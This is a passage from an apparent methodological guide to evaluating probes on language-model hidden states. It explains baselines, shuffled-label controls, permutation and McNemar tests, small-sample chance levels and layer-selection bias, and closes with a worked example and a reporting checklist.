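| The probe does better than class shares alone allow | Majority-class baseline for accuracy; the known no-signal score for balanced accuracy, kappa or AUROC |
| Neither the fitting procedure nor a search over layers produced the score | Shuffled labels, repeating the whole search |
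| The vectors offer more than simple features of the input | Text-only baseline |
| The probe has not just memorised words | Control task, or a test set of unseen words |
| The network learned the information in training | Untrained model |

### When to calculate and when to run a control

Majority-class accuracy can be calculated without an experiment. The researcher finds the most common label in the training set and counts the test items that have it. If 140 of 200 do, the baseline is 70%. If the training set has been balanced so that no class is the most common, the share of the largest class in the test set is a safe reference.

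Random predictions on the test set add no information when a formula gives their expected score. With 140 items in one class and 60 in the other, labels drawn in proportion to the class shares are right 58% of the time on average. A single draw has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so it could score 54% or 62%, and averaging 1,000 draws gives about 58% again. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) includes a baseline that gives every item the same score, which has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. Running it can expose a bug in the scoring code but provides no information about the probe. Random draws are more useful for a metric whose expected score has no simple formula, such as one that gives partial credit for near misses.

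A probe trained on random vectors is a good check on the pipeline, because a balanced accuracy or AUROC clearly above chance suggests an error in the code. When the probe overfits, its accuracy falls below the majority-class baseline, so it can reveal overfitting but can't replace that baseline.

He and colleagues used Gaussian vectors only for this limited purpose and tested other explanations with other controls. They trained one probe on the prompt's tokens, to see whether surface features were enough, and another on the language model at step 0, to see what a probe could decode before the model was trained. They also kept prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names in the same cross-validation fold. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56.

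A baseline with shuffled labels can fail to reveal that a cue in the text, such as answer length, predicts the label. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed four language models for whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. A separate model had rewritten the correct and wrong answers to 500 questions in four styles, including textbook prose and clinical notes. On textbook prose, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775, while shuffled labels gave scores near 0.5. But the rewritten correct answers tended to be longer than the wrong ones, and a classifier that used only word count scored between 0.60 and 0.77.

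Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original answers, where word counts had almost no predictive value, and the probes averaged 0.653. They conclude that the signal is not an artefact of length. That seems right for part of the signal, but the drop from 0.775 suggests that length, or something else about the rewriting, contributed a good deal.

A text-only baseline can also be too weak. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a probe on another language model as a stronger baseline. It probes a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts derail its responses, and balanced accuracy peaks at 0.866. The same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model, which never produced those responses, reaches 0.72. Much of the larger model's margin over 0.5 therefore reflects information that another model can also extract from the prompt.

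### The uncertainty of a single score

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate of accuracy on new examples of the same kind. If a probe has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test items, the binomial standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For 70% accuracy on 200 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200} = 0.032$, or 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 63.6% to 76.4%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,100 items.

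Linked test items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Mishra and colleagues had 200 test statements about 100 facts, with one statement giving the correct answer and one giving a wrong answer for each fact. They calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets from the original one with replacement and recalculating the score on each. They drew whole facts so that both statements about a fact stayed together. If a probe always got both statements right or both wrong, 70% accuracy would have a standard error of 4.6 points, the same as with 100 independent statements.

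Retraining the probe with different random seeds and scoring every run on the same test set shows how much the randomness in training affects the score, not how the probe would do on new examples. A logistic regression trained to convergence on the same data gives the same predictions every time, so ten runs would have a standard deviation of zero, but the standard error on 200 test items would still be 3.2 points.

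A neural probe's accuracy varies between training runs, but averaging over runs reduces that variation. Suppose 50 runs average 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of one point. The 95% interval for the average over training runs is ±0.3 points, while the uncertainty about accuracy on new examples remains about ±6 points. More runs would narrow the first interval but barely change the second. The same applies to repeated random-vector probes, whose average can be very precise for one set of test labels.

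Repeated subsampling from the same pool of examples has a similar limit. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the range of results over 30 balanced subsamples, and warns that this range does not measure the uncertainty from sampling questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gains over the text-only baseline on questions about events before the training cutoff and on questions about obscure facts had ranges entirely above zero. When the study resampled individual questions instead, both gains were consistent with zero.

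### Comparing two scores on the same test set

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a common but poor way to test whether two scores differ, even when the scores come from separate test sets. If both scores have standard error $s$, their 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches $3.92s$. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so a difference of $2.77s$ is significant at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals not to overlap amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level.

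The rule is usually even stricter when two probes share a test set. They tend to get the same easy items right and the same hard ones wrong, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared variation.

Overlapping intervals do not show that two conditions are equal, as Mishra and colleagues correctly state. Small neural networks had an AUROC 0.037 higher on average than their linear probes, but they conclude that the networks extracted no meaningful additional signal because the intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 cases. Overlap can't support that conclusion, and a paired comparison would have been a better test.

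For accuracy, a paired comparison uses only the items that exactly one classifier gets right. Let $b$ be the number that only the probe gets right and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right. The probe's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the $b+c$ items at least this unevenly, where $b$ counts the items only the probe gets right and $c$ those only the baseline gets right. Suppose a probe scores 70% and a text-only baseline 65% on 200 items, so their separate confidence intervals overlap heavily. If $b = 14$ and $c = 4$, the five-point lead has a standard error of 2.1 points and a p-value of 0.03. If $b = 40$ and $c = 30$, the same lead has a standard error of 4.2 points and a p-value of about 0.28. Readers who see only the two accuracies can't tell these cases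 apart.

When a probe is compared with the majority-class baseline in a two-class task, $b$ is the number of the probe's rare-class predictions that are right and $c$ is the number that are wrong. The refusal probe in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* has $b = 122$ and $c = 33$. It therefore gets 89 more of the 549 items right than the baseline does, a difference of 16.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2.

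For AUROC or F1, a paired bootstrap serves the same purpose. The researcher draws test items with replacement, calculates both scores on the same draw, records the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses this test to compare a probe on the last layer alone with a method that combines several layers, and finds a difference with p below 0.001 in all nine conditions. If some items are linked, the researcher should draw whole groups of linked items.

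### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often the whole procedure would score this well if the labels had nothing to do with the vectors. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains and scores the probe, and repeats this $N$ times. If $m$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$\frac{m+1}{N+1} .$$

The extra 1 counts the real labelling, which under the null hypothesis is one more random arrangement. The p-value therefore can't be lower than $1/(N+1)$. With 20 permutations the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, however far the real score is above the shuffled ones. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a p-value of about 0.005 for layers that scored higher than all 200 shuffled runs, which is the lowest value 200 runs can give.

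The number of permutations limits how small a p-value can be, which matters most when a study runs many tests. If a researcher tests 12 layers and divides the 5% threshold by 12 to correct for this, no layer can be significant with fewer than 239 permutations. A few permutations can still give a rough estimate of the no-signal score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten, too few for a p-value below 0.09, but its real probes score at or near 1.000 on a task where the shuffled average is about 0.24.

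Some labels in *Refit the Probe* are more common at particular positions in a sequence, so the paper swaps whole label sequences between examples. This makes scores on the shuffled labels match what a probe could achieve from position alone.

In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) present label permutation as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure, and note that it is used extensively in computational biology. Researchers who decode brain recordings have also studied the problem closely, because they often have fewer than 100 trials.

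### Chance levels in small samples

In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) showed how far accuracy can differ from its expected value. They generated 100 datasets of Gaussian noise, divided each into arbitrary classes of equal size, and ran three kinds of classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. This setup is essentially a random-vector probe on small, balanced datasets. With fewer than 100 examples, some two-class accuracies reached 70%, and some four-class accuracies reached 50%.

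They also calculated how high an accuracy must be to count as significant. With $c$ equal classes, the probability of getting at least $z$ of $n$ items right by guessing is

$$\sum_{i=z}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^i\left(\frac{c-1}{c}\right)^{n-i} .$$

For two classes, accuracy must exceed these thresholds:

| Items | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
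| 40 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 57.0% |

These thresholds are too low when the classes are unequal. If 70% of examples belong to one class, replacing $1/c$ with 0.7 raises the 5% threshold for 200 items from 56% to about 75.5%. A paired test against the majority-class baseline is usually more sensitive because it uses the test set's actual labels.

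Changing the cross-validation settings did not solve the problem of small samples. Five folds gave much the same spread as ten, leaving out one example at a time gave a wider one, and repeating the procedure 20 times made a negligible difference. Small samples produced accuracies well above chance in real recordings as well as in simulated noise, even when Combrisson and Jerbi tried to decode brain activity from before a stimulus appeared, which could not yet reflect the stimulus. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) also finds that small samples leave brain-imaging results with large error bars.

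The binomial formula assumes that test results are independent, but cross-validation makes them dependent because the training sets overlap. In Combrisson and Jerbi's simulations, permutation thresholds were only slightly stricter than binomial ones, but they cite other work that advises against using the formula with fewer than 100 examples. NIMH's *MVPA 7*, teaching slides on brain imaging, recommends a binomial test without cross-validation and a permutation test with it.

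*Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a 2026 paper on brain–computer interfaces, applies binomial thresholds to most of its results and reruns the full pipeline on shuffled labels for a six-class task. It then uses a paired t-test to compare each participant's real accuracy with the shuffled scores. This seems a mistake, because the t-test tests whether the real accuracy differs from the average shuffled score, and with enough shuffles even a tiny difference becomes significant. Counting the shuffled scores that reach the real one avoids this problem.

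*Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that testing a classifier's accuracy can miss differences between two populations that a direct statistical test would find. If the claim is only that two classes have different representations, a direct test may be better.

### How picking the best layer raises the no-signal score

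Picking the best layer can raise a score through luck alone, as Mishra and colleagues' shuffled-label results show. They trained probes at every second layer of each model, about 15 layers in all, and picked the best layer using the same 200 statements on which they reported the score. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer, it averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and writing style, and reached 0.622 in one of them.

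Chance alone can explain this rise. With 100 correct and 100 wrong statements, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 0.04. The highest of 15 independent scores is on average 1.7 standard errors above the mean of 0.5, which gives 0.57. Real layers resemble one another, so their scores are not independent and the expected maximum should be slightly lower, as it was.

A fair baseline for a probe's best-layer score is the shuffled control's best-layer score, even though the paper describes the shuffled scores as near chance. Using this baseline instead of 0.5 makes little difference on textbook prose, where the real probes averaged 0.775 and the shuffled ones 0.539. On clinical notes, the real probes averaged 0.631 and the shuffled ones 0.578. If both averages come from the same test statements, the real probes' margin on clinical notes is about five points, rather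 than the 13 points measured from 0.5.

The effect is larger in smaller datasets. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) probed four Polish language models for whether a prompt named a famous person or an invented one, with 42 of each. He shuffled the labels 1,000 times, each time refitting the probe at every layer and choosing the best layer again. The scores with shuffled labels averaged about 0.65, and their 95th percentile was between 0.721 and 0.742, depending on the model.

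Part of that rise occurred because Brzezinka reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so no score could be below 0.5. With 42 examples per class, this alone would raise the average no-signal score to about 0.55, and picking the best layer raised it further. The real probes scored between 0.99 and 1.00, which is too high for this inflation to explain.

Brzezinka had less success separating correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes. Five of the 11 probe scores were no higher than the score from a single shuffle. The best probe reached 0.929, but he calls the result suggestive because one of the classes had only nine athletes.

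Choosing the layer on a separate validation set, or by cross-validation within the training set, removes the bias from the reported score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cross-validation on the training data to choose among 32 layers, so the choice cannot bias the scores on its evaluation sets. Another option is nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice of layer inside each training fold and scores the chosen layer on the held-out fold.

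The bias from choosing a layer on the test set varies widely between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported peak by an average of 0.034 across 36 cases, and by as much as 0.191. In nine cases, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the output layer only because it was chosen on the test set. By contrast, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a bias of 0.001 to 0.019 on its tasks, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found at most 0.010.

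A fair selection rule can give a reliable score without identifying which of several neighbouring layers is best. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), nested cross-validation on 444 programming tasks chose layer 30 in only 16 of 50 splits and layer 29 in 13.

Every control should repeat the selection procedure used for the real probe. For a shuffled-label control, this means refitting the probe at every layer on the shuffled labels, choosing the penalty and layer again, and recording only the selected probe's score. Comparing the best of 32 real layers with one shuffled probe at a fixed layer gives the real probe 32 chances at a high score and the control only one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* selected its probe from 29 layers and its text-only baseline from four versions. The paper warns that the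 probe's lead would be slightly positive even without a signal, and its shuffled-label control showed that leads of about one point should not count as evidence.

Random vectors are less suitable for this purpose than shuffled labels. If each layer gets its own independent set of random vectors, the control has more independent chances to score high by luck than the real probe, whose layers resemble one another. Shuffling the labels preserves that resemblance because it leaves the layers' vectors unchanged.

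### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 sentences, 70% in class A and 30% in class B. The researcher splits them into 1,600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, with the same class proportions in each set. The probe is an unregularised least-squares classifier on 768-dimensional vectors, and the researcher chooses one of 12 layers by balanced accuracy on the validation set. The results for the probe and the text-only baseline are invented. The averages for random vectors and shuffled labels come from the earlier formula for overfitting.

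| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Probe's lead in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 81.0% | 75.0% | |
| Majority class | 70.0% | 50.0% | 11.0 points (4.2 to 17.8) |
| Text-only baseline | 74.0% | 67.1% | 7.0 points (1.2 to 12.8) |
| Random-vector probe, average of 20 seeds | 57.0% | 50.0% | Pipeline check only |
| Shuffled labels, average of 999 runs | 57.0% | 50.0% | p = 0.001 for balanced accuracy |

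The probe predicted class B for 50 test sentences and was right on 36 and wrong on 14, which gives it an 11-point lead over the majority-class baseline. Only the probe was right on 25 sentences and only the text-only baseline on 11, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03, even though the confidence intervals for their accuracies overlap (75.6 to 86.4% for the probe and 67.9 to 80.1% for the text-only baseline).

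None of the 999 shuffled runs reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, so the p-value is 0.001, the minimum for that number of permutations. The researcher could claim that the vectors carry information about the property beyond the class shares, and probably somewhat more than the text-only baseline could extract. The 24-point gap between the probe and the random-vector probe should not be the main result.

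A reader can check a comparison like this if the paper reports:

- the number of examples of each class in the training, validation and test sets
- the metric, the class it treats as positive, and the type of averaging over classes
- the distribution, scale and number of dimensions of the random vectors, and whether each example, each word or each training pass gets a new one
- any class weighting or resampling, the penalty on the weights, and whether the probe has an intercept
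- the number of seeds, and whether each seed changes the initial weights, the random vectors, the shuffled labels or the data split
- the rule for choosing the layer and other settings, the data used for that choice, and whether the controls repeat it
- an interval for each score and each paired difference, the unit of resampling, and the number of permutations behind any p-value
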